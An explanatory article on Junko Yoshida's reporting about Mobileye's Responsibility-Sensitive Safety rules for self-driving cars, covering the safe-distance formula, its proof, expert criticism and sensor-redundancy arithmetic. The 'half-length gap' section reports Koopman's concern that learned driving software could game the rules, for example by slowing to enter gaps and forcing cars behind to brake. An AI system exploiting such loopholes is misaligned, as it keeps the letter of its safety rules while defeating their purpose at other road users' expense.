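# Junko Yoshida's reporting on Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model

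## What RSS is and how Yoshida came to cover it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how a self-driving car should behave around other road users. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology that Intel had just bought, published it in October 2017. The rules define how much space a car must keep, when the loss of that space makes a situation dangerous, and what the car must then do. Mobileye claimed that a car following them would never cause an accident, although other drivers might still crash into it. RSS belongs to the part of an autonomous vehicle (AV) that decides what to do, which engineers call planning or driving policy. Perception, which works out from sensor data what is around the car, is a separate problem.

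Amnon Shashua developed computer-vision technology as a professor at the Hebrew University and co-founded Mobileye in 1999 to commercialize it, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*. The company became known for advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), which help a human driver who remains responsible for the car. By 2017 it was the world's largest supplier of cameras for these systems, according to the Intel press release that launched RSS. Intel had announced that March that it would buy Mobileye, and paid $15.3 billion (Solomon, 2020, *Mobileye's self-driving car on streets of Jerusalem*). When RSS appeared, Shashua was Mobileye's chief executive and a senior vice president of Intel. Shashua's main collaborator on RSS was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, then Mobileye's vice president of technology and later its chief technology officer.

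### Yoshida and the articles

Junko Yoshida worked at a Japanese consumer electronics company for eleven years before becoming a journalist. She began writing for the electronics trade publication EE Times in 1990, according to InformationWeek's *Junko Yoshida*. Over three decades there, she was Tokyo correspondent, US West Coast bureau chief, European bureau chief and finally editor-in-chief, according to her Embedded Vision Summit biography. She later became editor-in-chief of the Ojo-Yoshida Report, a news site that began in 2021 with the announcement *The Ojo Yoshida Report Explores the Unintended Consequences of Technology Innovation*. She now works independently and publishes Junko's Tech Probe on Substack.

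EE Times' coverage of RSS and of the cars built around it runs over three years:

- 27 October 2017. Ten days after the launch, Yoshida (2017), in *Experts Weigh in on Mobileye's AV Safety Model*, put the proposal to two academics, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of Duke University.
- 22 May 2018. Yoshida (2018), in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, reported on a press event in Jerusalem, where Mobileye drove reporters around in a car with twelve cameras and no other sensors.
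- December 2019. EE Times covered Intel's effort to turn RSS into a standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.
- 9 October 2020. Yoshida interviewed Jack Weast, Mobileye's vice president for autonomous vehicle standards, for the podcast segment EE Times' *Bumper Bowling and Driver Safety*.
- October 2020. Yoshida went frame by frame through two unedited films of a Mobileye car in Jerusalem traffic, an exercise that Mobileye afterwards summarized on its own site.
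- October 2020. A follow-up column, *'Driving Policy' Meets Robocar Brains* (2020), appeared in EE Times Asia. A blog's repost of it, dated 18 October, names no author, but the writer mentions having just written the analysis of the films, which points to Yoshida.

The 2017 article began from a controversy among readers, who had objected that an industry was defining safety for its own product. Some asked whether being safe was the same as not being at fault. Mobileye had invited that question when Shashua launched RSS on 17 October 2017, in a talk at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul that was largely about blame. He called on industry and policymakers to agree in advance on standards for assigning fault when human-driven and self-driving cars collide. Dan Galves, a Mobileye vice president, told Insurance Journal, in *How to Make a Driverless Car Blameless* (2017), that any useful autonomous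 vehicle would be involved in accidents. If so, a manufacturer needs a way to show which accidents its car caused.

### Why Mobileye wanted a model

Liability was only part of the motive for RSS. In the founding paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) make the technical case that nobody can establish the safety of an AV's decisions by driving it a long way and counting the crashes.

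"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human record in the United States at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The paper assumes that the public will not accept machines that are merely as good as people, and it sets the target a thousand times lower, at one fatality per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The figure is a judgement based on analogies with airbags and aviation; the paper compares it to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in flight. To test a claim about an event that rare, a developer needs at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Yoshida reported in 2018 that Intel had promised a test fleet of some 100 cars by the end of that year. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 1,100 years to drive a billion hours.

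Even this much testing is a minimum. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the chance of no fatal accident in that time is at least e⁻², or about 13.5 percent (closer to 37 percent for very small p). A billion hours without a fatal accident therefore cannot reliably distinguish a car that just misses the target from one that never crashes.

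A change to the planning software might introduce a failure that the earlier version did not have, so in the authors' view the 30 billion miles must be driven again. This is a worst-case argument. A small edit may well leave most of the old evidence relevant, but the developer cannot show this from mileage alone. Perception software does not have this problem, because engineers can replay recorded sensor data through a new version and compare the output with what was really there. They cannot test planning software this way, because other drivers react to what the car does and their recorded behavior would stay the same.

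"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" rejects validation by simulation for a similar reason. Suppose a simulator reproduces the real accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. The developer then switches to a second policy, which once in a hundred million cases makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The first validation didn't test how simulated humans respond to that manoeuvre, so the simulator may miss the crash. The paper also argues against relying on counts of disengagements, the moments when a safety driver has to take over, because a company can keep the number low by testing on easy roads.

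Koopman agreed with this part of the proposal but had reservations about much of the rest. Koopman told Yoshida that brute-force testing would not make AVs safe enough for full-scale deployment, and that a precise definition of "safe" was useful because without one nobody could measure whether a car was safe enough.

### The five rules

Mobileye's alternative is to define careful driving first and then prove that a car does it. The idea comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes a duty of care on anyone doing something that could hurt others. They must take reasonable care, and courts decide what "reasonable" means case by case. RSS is an attempt to express one interpretation mathematically.

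Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the interpretation to match what people already regard as careful and to leave the car able to drive. An AV that changed lanes only when nobody else would need to adjust their speed would be very careful, but it would block traffic in most cities. Engineers must also be able to verify that the car obeys the interpretation, which is hard because an action that looks innocent now may lead to an unavoidable crash later.

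The model formalizes five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give, which a car may not simply take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident whenever it is possible to do so without causing another.

None of them guarantees that the car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Forbidding the car to enter such situations would mean, in the words of the RSS paper, "staying in the parking lot".

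### The safe distance

The first rule shows how the method works. It sets how far back a car must stay to never hit the car in front, and the paper develops it for the simplest case, in which both cars travel the same way in one lane and never reverse.

The answer depends on the worst thing that could reasonably happen. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows for. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, at worst, is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the two still do not touch:

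d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols have the following meanings:

- d is the gap from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car, in metres.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, in metres per second.
- t is the rear car's response time, in seconds.
- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car may apply during the response time, in m/s².
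- b_min is the minimum rate at which the rear car must brake after the response time, in m/s².
- b_max is the hardest braking the model expects from the front car, in m/s².

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it begins to brake. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while it is stopping.

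As an illustration, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The front car brakes hard and stops after 25 m. The rear car travels 10.25 m during its response time, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. Its total is about 65.4 m, so it must start at least 40.4 m behind the front car to avoid a collision.

Changing one value at a time moves the answer a good deal:

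| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car guarantees braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 73.4 m |
| No upper limit on how hard the front car may brake | 65.4 m |

For comparison, Mobileye's *RSS Explained* notes that driving instructors teach beginners to leave two to three seconds, which is 40 to 60 m at 20 m/s. The first line of the table falls at the bottom of that range, while the 22 m gap is little more than one second and would look to many people like tailgating. That gap is also safe only if the car can brake at 6 m/s² whenever the worst case arises, whatever the road surface, and the RSS paper acknowledges that wet or icy roads call for different values.

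The last line of the table sets no limit on the front car's braking, so the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption, the most cautious one possible, because traffic could not flow normally. A lower b_max shortens the gaps but leaves more real situations in which the car in front brakes harder than the model allows for. The mathematics does not determine the right value, so the researchers propose that regulators choose it.

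### From the distance to a proof

When the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous. The car is no longer guaranteed to be able to stop in the worst case, though a crash may not be close. RSS then requires what it calls a proper response. During the response time, the car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

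The proof that this is enough goes by induction, which here means showing that a car in a safe situation always gets to the next safe situation without a crash in between:

1. The car starts from rest, and the proper response forbids it to set off while the situation is dangerous. Its first moment of driving is therefore safe.
2. From a safe moment, either the situation stays safe for good or at some later instant it becomes dangerous. Two cars cannot collide without first coming too close, so no collision can happen before that instant.
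3. At that instant the gap has only just reached the safe distance. By definition, this is enough room for the car to respond, brake and stop without touching the car in front, even if that car is braking as hard as b_max.
4. The car carries out its proper response. Either the gap opens up again, or the car stops and waits until it can safely move off. In both cases it is back in a safe situation, and the argument repeats from the second step.

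The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. If it does either, the proof no longer applies and a crash may follow. If every driver kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and admit that it is trivial on a single lane.

When several vehicles are nearby, RSS considers each one separately, works out the limit it places on the car's acceleration, and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the model's definitions are carefully chosen. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and a computer would have to solve the whole scene at once.

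RSS applies the same pattern to other situations. It sets a sideways safe distance for lane changes, and on bends it converts the curved road into straight-lane coordinates before applying the rules. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side must brake harder. With the values used above, and the car on its proper side braking at 3 m/s², they would need about 149 m between them.

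### RSS as a check on the driving software

In Mobileye's cars, software trained by machine learning proposes each action, and a separate RSS layer rejects any proposal that would break the rules, as Mobileye (2018) explained in a post of 16 May. RSS does not itself choose a route or decide when to overtake. Keeping RSS separate from the trained software is also the company's answer to the 30 billion miles. The proof depends only on what the RSS layer permits, so engineers can retrain the other software without repeating the proof.

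The point was easy to miss, even for Yoshida, who had followed RSS from the start. Shalev-Shwartz's explanation that RSS checks the car's AI was news to her when she wrote *'Driving Policy' Meets Robocar Brains*, three years after the launch. In the podcast, she was similarly surprised to learn from Weast that the safety model and the learned software were separate. Weast compared the arrangement to bumper bowling, in which inflatable tubes along the gutters keep a bad bowler's ball in the lane.

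Yoshida then asked whether relying on cameras alone had made the formal verification quicker. Weast told EE Times that the two were unrelated. Mobileye formally verifies the safety model. Vision systems are probabilistic, and everyone who builds them knows they sometimes fail.

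## What "provably safe" covers, and the doubts Yoshida reported

The founding paper on RSS calls Mobileye's driving policy "provably safe", meaning that an AV following it will never be to blame for a crash. Yoshida quoted that claim in October 2017. Readers were already objecting to the proposal, and Yoshida asked Koopman and Cummings what they thought of it.

Yoshida found the academics' first response "overwhelmingly positive", though the article quotes only two of them, Koopman and Cummings. Koopman thought it was great to see a rigorous first attempt, since every vehicle needs some way of deciding what it may do. He expected the field to try many formalizations before one worked in practice. Cummings appreciated how deeply Mobileye was thinking about the problem. Both regarded the proposal as only a first step, and most of the article is about what might go wrong with it.

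### Proofs and working cars

Cummings pointed out that provable safety was not a new idea in robotics and that its hardest problem had not changed. A proof that satisfies a computer scientist does not show safety in the way a test engineer would want. It establishes that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but the engineer needs to know whether a particular car, with its own sensors, brakes and code, meets those assumptions. Cummings gave software bugs as an example and referred Yoshida to a report on past car recalls caused by faulty software.

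Koopman said that some of Mobileye's assumptions would probably fail in the real world, and that others, which the authors didn't realize they had made, were almost certainly false. Koopman was still glad the paper listed the assumptions its authors knew about, because people could then test them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list hardware failures, software failures and sensing mistakes as ways their car could still cause an accident, so they did not promise software without bugs. Their goal for such accidents is the same one in a billion hours. At that rate, an American who drives 300 hours a year would average one every 3.3 million years. Cummings doubted that software failures would be nearly that rare, and the RSS proof does not address how often they occur.

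The sixth version of the paper, dated 27 October 2018, marks the boundary more clearly by separating functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety concerns broken hardware and software bugs. Nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work properly, and RSS deals only with this. The paper thus concedes Cummings's point, but the distinction also reduces the test engineers' work. They have to show that the RSS layer works and receives correct inputs, which is easier than showing that every decision of a learned driving policy is safe. In a later discussion of RSS on the LessWrong forum, under the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one participant suggested the more candid name "provable safety modulo assumptions".

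Cummings argued for something closer to a licence, which would require AVs to demonstrate the limits of their competence in situations from the mundane to the life-threatening. The US aviation regulator similarly makes human pilots demonstrate their knowledge, including how to reduce risk when something foreseeable goes wrong. In 2017 the AV industry had no agreed minimum standard and no plan for such tests.

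### Fault and safety

Koopman was less worried about the definition of safety than Mobileye's other critics were. If engineers define fault rigorously and build a car that is never at fault, the car is safe in that sense. If every car did the same, the roads would be reasonably safe. Koopman called this a reasonable starting point with some pitfalls. An AV that had a huge number of crashes would be a bad design even if a human were to blame for every one.

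Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, replied to this criticism on 28 November without naming Yoshida or the two academics. Shashua wrote that it was a misunderstanding to think Mobileye intended RSS to make manufacturers immune to liability, and that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as avoiding blame. If an AV has a green light but a car that ran a red light is blocking the junction, RSS gives the AV no right to hit that car, and the AV would be at fault if it did. The AV may even break traffic law to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line.

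Under RSS, a car may not cause a second accident to escape the first, even if the second looks less severe. Shashua says a car cannot judge severity reliably, since there might be a baby in the back seat of the other vehicle. If society wanted to allow such trade-offs, Mobileye could add a rule making whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it.

Mobileye itself encouraged the misunderstanding. In its launch text, Intel promised that cars would stay within a framework defined as safe "according to clear definitions of fault". Still, the junction example partly answers the objection, because in it the AV is responsible for avoiding some accidents that begin with other people's mistakes.

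Shashua also challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS and common sense would blame different parties. Mobileye had looked through a US government study that sorts 99.4 percent of six million crashes into 37 scenarios, and found none. This is evidence that RSS assigns blame sensibly, but it gives little indication of how many of those crashes an AV following RSS would avoid, which was Koopman's concern.

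The October 2018 version of the paper describes a crash for which nobody is to blame under RSS. An AV follows another car at a safe distance on a motorway. The car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the AV could not see, and the AV, with traffic beside it, hits the stationary vehicle. The AV has broken no rule, because RSS lets it assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. The swerving car broke a rule but was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered and rejected making the AV allow for a hidden obstacle. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), even with braking at 10 m/s², it would have to stay 45 m back, and they note that people commonly drive much closer than that. The crash could not happen if everyone obeyed RSS, but it can happen on a road shared with human drivers.

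A more recent criticism concerns the word "responsibility". *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure of how far each road user's actions restrict what others can do. It argues that RSS ignores the philosophical notion of responsibility and so cannot assign it for past events. That claim is too strong if responsibility means breaking a rule, because RSS defines its rules precisely. But RSS cannot express that two drivers each contributed to a crash, or how much each contributed.

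### The half-length gap

Koopman also expected AVs to "learn to game the system". Human drivers find loopholes in the rules of the road, and a machine-learning system probably would too, but without common sense about the spirit of the rules.

Koopman gave the example of a line of AVs in one lane with a single gap that has half a car's length to spare. A human driver cuts into the gap, then brakes hard to get some distance from the car in front. There is no longer enough room for everyone, so at least one AV further back is in an unsafe position.

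In the earlier example, where cars travel at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 40.4 m, the gap is about 42.6 m if cars are 4.5 m long. A human driver who cuts in leaves only 38 m to divide between the space in front and the space behind, although RSS requires 40.4 m in each. Under RSS, the human is responsible for a reckless cut-in, but the AV behind must still try to avoid a crash. If the AV has 19 m, is holding a steady speed and brakes as hard as the human does, it stops in time, because it loses only the 10 m it covers before reacting. With less than 10 m, it may hit the human's car. The AVs further back still have their full safe distances and can slow down in turn.

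Koopman thought this exact case belonged with the no-win situations the paper already acknowledges. The worry was that an AV might discover something similar that never breaks its safety rules.

RSS would stop an AV from copying the manoeuvre directly. To join the lane at 20 m/s, the AV needs about 85 m, which covers its own length and a safe distance in front and behind. But the formula can be gamed to some extent. If the AV first slows to 15 m/s, it needs only 15 m in front and 51 m behind, or 71 m including its own length, and the car behind then has to brake for it. Driving software trained to make progress in dense traffic could learn to slow down to enter gaps that would otherwise be too short. Every car would still obey RSS and none would crash, though the drivers behind might reasonably be annoyed.

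The same move becomes dangerous if the model's assumptions are too optimistic. A gap of 51 m is enough only if the driver behind reacts within half a second, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 84 m. Koopman had suspected that loopholes might come from uncertain measurements or from assumptions that designers have to make in practice, and the reaction time is one such assumption.

### Driving among people

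Human drivers cannot see the safe distance that an AV is trying to keep. Koopman asked whether a person who came an inch too close would take all the blame for a crash, and argued that fault rules must be in terms people can follow. In heavy traffic, drivers would cut into the large gaps that AVs left. Koopman also told Yoshida that "plays well with others" is an important trait in an AV. An AV that was too conservative to fit into the flow of traffic, or that braked in panic when gentler braking would do, could provoke crashes for which it bore no blame.

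RSS partly addresses panic braking. In the October 2018 version, the rules also forbid the car in front from braking harder than b_max, the limit the car behind relies on. An AV that braked harder than this would be responsible if the car behind then hit it. But a needless stop at a rate just below b_max would break no rule, and a human driver following too closely would get the blame.

Experience with robotaxis has made this objection more concrete. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of AV problems in cities, describes how AVs usually respond to uncertainty by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on their hazard lights. It argues that in complex and urgent situations stopping is not the same as being safe, and that an AV must also respond to what the people around it need. The survey covers AVs in general, but RSS is open to the same criticism because its proof treats a car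 that has braked to a standstill as having done its duty. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), another recent review, repeats the complaint that RSS makes overly simple assumptions about other road users in mixed traffic, but it relies on critics from 2020 and adds no new test.

### From blame to duty of care

The paper changed considerably in the year after Yoshida's article. An early version describes RSS as a model that formalizes "accident blame", with the ultimate goal that a car should never cause an accident for which it is to "blame". The October 2018 version presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care and includes a section on compensating for other people's improper behavior.

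RSS precisely defines its fifth rule, about avoiding accidents. When another road user fails to respond properly, the autonomous vehicle (AV) projects that user's current motion forward and looks for a way to brake or swerve that avoids the collision and restores a safe distance. The AV must take such a maneuver if it can do so without violating its duties to everyone else. Under RSS, a car that could have avoided a crash this way but didn't is responsible, even if someone else created the danger.

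The safe-distance formula also changed. The early text assumed that both cars brake equally hard, at the maximum rate. With 8 m/s² for each, the running example would need a gap of about 13 m. The later version assumes that the rear car brakes at a lower guaranteed rate, which gives the 40.4 m. The rear car must keep further back, but it no longer has to make an emergency stop whenever the gap becomes too small.

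The October 2018 text still contains the sentence Yoshida quoted, almost word for word, and some of its definitions still call the moment when a situation turns dangerous the "blame time". The dates do not show that criticism caused the revision. In November 2017, Shashua was already describing RSS as more than a way to avoid blame, and the acknowledgments thank Weast for help in writing the fourth version, so the text had been revised several times by then.

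### Testing the proof

The central claim is mathematical, and others have since checked part of it by computer. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the rules for a single lane in a formal language and proved them with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about machines in motion. In their model, a car at a safe distance may choose any acceleration within its limits, and one that is too close must respond properly. They proved that no sequence of permitted choices ends in a collision. The key step is to show that if both cars braked, the rear car would never stop beyond the front car's stopping point. They also proved the rule for two cars driving toward each other.

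A second result is that the safe distance is the smallest possible. If the cars start any closer, some permitted sequence of actions leads to a crash. The formula therefore leaves no margin for a wrong assumption.

Strauss and Mitsch also partly addressed the test engineer's question. They translated a controller into Python by steps that preserve the proof if rounding errors are ignored, and built monitors that raise an alarm when a car departs from the model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating when it should have begun to brake, and the monitor caught the error early enough to prevent the collision. Their work covers a simple model of two cars, not Mobileye's own software. The model leaves out tire friction, and Strauss and Mitsch left the rules for sideways movement to future work.

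The missing margin matters when a real car does something the model excludes. In the running example, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead, it stops in 20 m. The rear car still needs 65.4 m in the worst case, so its 40.4 m gap is 5 m too short, and it hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). This collision happens only if everything else is also at its worst. If the rear car braked at just over 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, it would stop in time.

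Koopman returned to the problem in a joint project with Intel to check and improve RSS. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) note that most vehicles are not built to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but that some on public roads probably can. An owner may have fitted better brakes or tires, and the AV behind cannot detect this.

The AV's own braking is uncertain too. Friction limits how hard a car can brake. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and on a bend the tires need some of their grip for turning. Koopman and colleagues set out the physics, and a few sample values show how much it can matter. A friction coefficient of 0.5 is plausible for a wet road, and 0.1 for ice:

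| Road | Hardest possible braking |
|---|---|
| Flat and straight, friction 0.5 | 4.9 m/s² |
| Downhill at 1 in 10, friction 0.5 | 3.9 m/s² |
| Flat bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s, friction 0.5 | 2.8 m/s² |
| Downhill at 1 in 10, friction 0.1 | 0 |

The rear car in the running example relies on braking at 4 m/s², which is possible only on the first of these roads. On the last, it cannot slow down at all, so no following distance would be enough.

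Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula doesn't cover. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but if the rear car has better brakes, they may collide while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second at steady speed, while the front car is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of about 21 m, but the cars need 23.5 m to avoid touching. The original proof and the machine-checked one both exclude this case, since they assume that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest expected braking. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover it.

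A car that always allowed for an icy hill would keep such large gaps that nobody would want to use it, so they proposed dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own strict limits, and proving safety within each. The proof then holds if the car has correctly identified the conditions it is in, which remains a matter of probability. Researchers continue to adapt the model to new settings. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

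### Mobileye's methodology since 2024

Mobileye no longer rests its safety case on RSS alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 26 November 2024) discusses how safe a self-driving car must be. One common benchmark is the average time between failures, which indicates whether a system has accidents less often than a human driver. Mobileye's methodology now includes a statistical comparison of this kind and adds a duty to exclude unreasonable risk. The comparison alone would not be enough, because a car could beat the human average and still fail every time in some situation that any careful driver would handle.

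This is a change of emphasis for a company whose founding paper had called attempts to guarantee safety from mileage "naive at best". In *Developer perspective*, slides from June 2019, Weast (2019) presented the statistical argument as a first try at defining safe driving and explained why it was insufficient. Miles driven in one place are not equivalent to miles in another, and Weast repeated the founding paper's objection to counting disengagements. Those criticisms still apply to statistics used on their own.

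In the newer methodology, RSS covers the driving policy's decisions, while Mobileye treats perception as a separate source of critical failures. Koopman described to Yoshida a badly designed AV with a huge number of crashes that were all somebody else's fault. The statistical comparison could also detect such a car, but only if it counted every crash the car was in, regardless of blame.

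## Whether the car sees correctly: Yoshida on Mobileye's sensing claims

The RSS proof applies to the road as the car's perception system represents it. In the earlier example, an AV travelling at 20 m/s keeps at least 40.4 m from the car in front and brakes when the gap gets too small. If perception misses the car in front, the RSS layer has no gap to check and will let the AV drive straight on, so the AV can crash despite the proof. Mobileye formally verifies only the safety model, as Weast told Yoshida in 2020, so it needs another kind of evidence that its cars see correctly.

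Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe two sensing mistakes that matter for safety: a miss, where the system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, and a ghost, where it classifies a safe situation as dangerous. A ghost can make the car brake hard for no reason while travelling at speed with another car close behind.

Small measurement errors can also change what the car ought to do. Suppose an AV is travelling at 30 m/s and a stationary vehicle is 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the AV's lane, the AV must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. If it is at the side of the road, the AV doesn't need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, an error of about 3 percent of the distance. The RSS paper therefore measures sideways position relative to the lane. It predicts that ordinary measurement errors will seldom be dangerous, because a car that drives comfortably stays well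 clear of the minimum distances.

### True redundancy and its arithmetic

Mobileye's target is one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing this directly would take a billion hours of recordings, which is as many hours as 3.3 million American drivers spend driving in a year.

Mobileye addresses this with a design it calls true redundancy. One system builds a full picture of the road from cameras, and another builds its own from radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light. Mobileye intends each to be able to drive the car alone. The usual alternative is to merge the raw data from all the sensors and build one picture from it. In Intel's *If You Can Drive in Jerusalem, You Can Drive (Almost) Anywhere* (2018), Shashua compared a merged system to a string of Christmas lights that goes dark when one bulb burns out.

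If each system fails once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/30,000 × 1/30,000, or about one in 900 million. Mobileye would therefore need to test each system for only about 30,000 hours, roughly the square root of a billion. Engineers can do this in the laboratory with recorded data. As with road mileage, this is only a minimum, and 95 percent confidence would require about 90,000 hours with no failures.

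The founding paper contains a more careful version that uses a majority vote among three systems. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger, so one system's mistake can neither hide a danger nor create a ghost. Simple voting between two systems cannot give both protections. If the car brakes whenever either one reports danger, misses become very rare but ghosts become more frequent. Two systems that each produce a ghost every 30,000 hours would together produce one about every 15,000 hours.

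Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require less than full independence. Their condition, "one side c-approximate independence", is that for any two systems

P(both fail) ≤ c · P(one fails) · P(the other fails)

Full independence satisfies this with c = 1. A value of 10 allows the two systems to fail together ten times as often as they would if they were independent. If each system's probability of a miss is at most p, and so is its probability of a ghost, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6cp². The 6 comes from multiplying the three possible pairs of systems by the two kinds of mistake.

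From this, the researchers conclude that about 10⁵ hours of data would be enough, where a direct test would need 10⁹. If p is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound is 6c × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target only if c is below about 1.7, not far from full independence. The scheme could still work with c = 100, but each system would have to fail no more than once in about 775,000 hours to meet the target. That is hard to test, but much easier than testing for a billion hours.

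### Do the systems fail independently?

As early as October 2017, Koopman told Yoshida it was hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the paper assumed, and that someone would have to demonstrate that independence in practice.

A small overlap is enough to upset the arithmetic. Suppose that each system fails once in 30,000 hours and that 1 percent of one system's failures also disable the other. The two then fail together once in 3 million hours, about 300 times the target rate. That would still compare well with the human record of one fatal accident per million hours, but it is nowhere near the thousandfold improvement that Mobileye promised. The table shows the effect of other overlaps:

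| Share of one system's failures that also disable the other | Joint failures, if each system fails once in 30,000 hours | How rarely each system must fail to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | One in 900 million hours | One in 32,000 hours |
| 0.1% | One in 30 million hours | One in 1 million hours |
| 1% | One in 3 million hours | One in 10 million hours |
| 10% | One in 300,000 hours | One in 100 million hours |

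The saving in data therefore depends largely on whether the overlap shrinks as the systems improve. If making each system ten times more reliable also cuts the overlapping share to a tenth, c stays constant and the required data stays manageable. If the overlapping share stays at 1 percent, most of the saving disappears.

Showing that the overlap is small also takes a long time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of camera failures also disable the radar and lidar, engineers would have to examine about 300 camera failures and find no overlap. At one failure every 30,000 hours, they would need 9 million hours of recordings from cars that carry both systems.

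In the RSS paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that sensor errors are independent because different sensors make different kinds of mistake. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss an object, while lidar is likely to report a ghost because the lidar's light reflects off particles in the air. They count misses and ghosts separately, so these would not count as joint failures. They add that the affected systems would make the car drive slowly in thick fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

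These are good reasons to expect less overlap than between two cameras, but they do not give a value for c. They also concern the sensors more than the software that interprets their data. In a book chapter that Yoshida quoted in the same article, Cummings wrote that AV vision systems have many weaknesses, some of which come from the software.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Image Sensors World's *Mobileye Autonomous Car Fails in Demo* quotes the preliminary findings of US investigators. Radar and lidar had both registered the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact. The software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and identified a need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before the impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control. The accident shows that two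 working sensors are of limited use if a single program misreads both. Mobileye's two separate pictures of the road are a sensible precaution against this, provided that the two sets of software do not have the same weaknesses.

The pair Koopman named, radar and lidar, matters less in the two-system design because both now belong to the same system. That system must still be independent of the cameras, because Mobileye still calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the two systems' chances. It also tries to make each system more robust by using different methods within it. The camera system, for example, detects vehicles both by recognizing their appearance and by triangulating between several cameras.

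### Cameras alone in Jerusalem

On 17 May 2018, Intel and Mobileye took reporters through Jerusalem in a car that relied only on cameras. Yoshida reported that 35 of the promised 100 or so cars were available for testing. She was impatient with AI developers and "tech-gullible media" who still marvelled at faster processors and better sensors. She thought it more important to ask how anyone could be sure that the sensors gave accurate information, whether anyone could explain an AI's decisions and, above all, how to validate the safety of the whole car.

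Mobileye deliberately left radar and lidar off the car, which had eight cameras for a long-range view all around it and four for parking. Shashua wrote that the company wanted first to prove that cameras could support everything from perception to control of the car, and that it would add radar and lidar in the coming weeks. A successful ride could show that the camera system was able to drive, but not how rarely it failed or whether radar and lidar would fail at the same moments.

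An Ars Technica article from the same month, *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, was also sceptical. It repeated Koopman's doubt and suggested that Mobileye had a commercial motive for avoiding long road tests. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven more than six million test miles and could open a taxi service in one easy area at a time, but Mobileye sold technology to carmakers, whose customers would expect a self-driving car to work everywhere. In the same article, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid of Navigant Research warned that combining two sensing systems takes a lot of extra code, which can have its own bugs.

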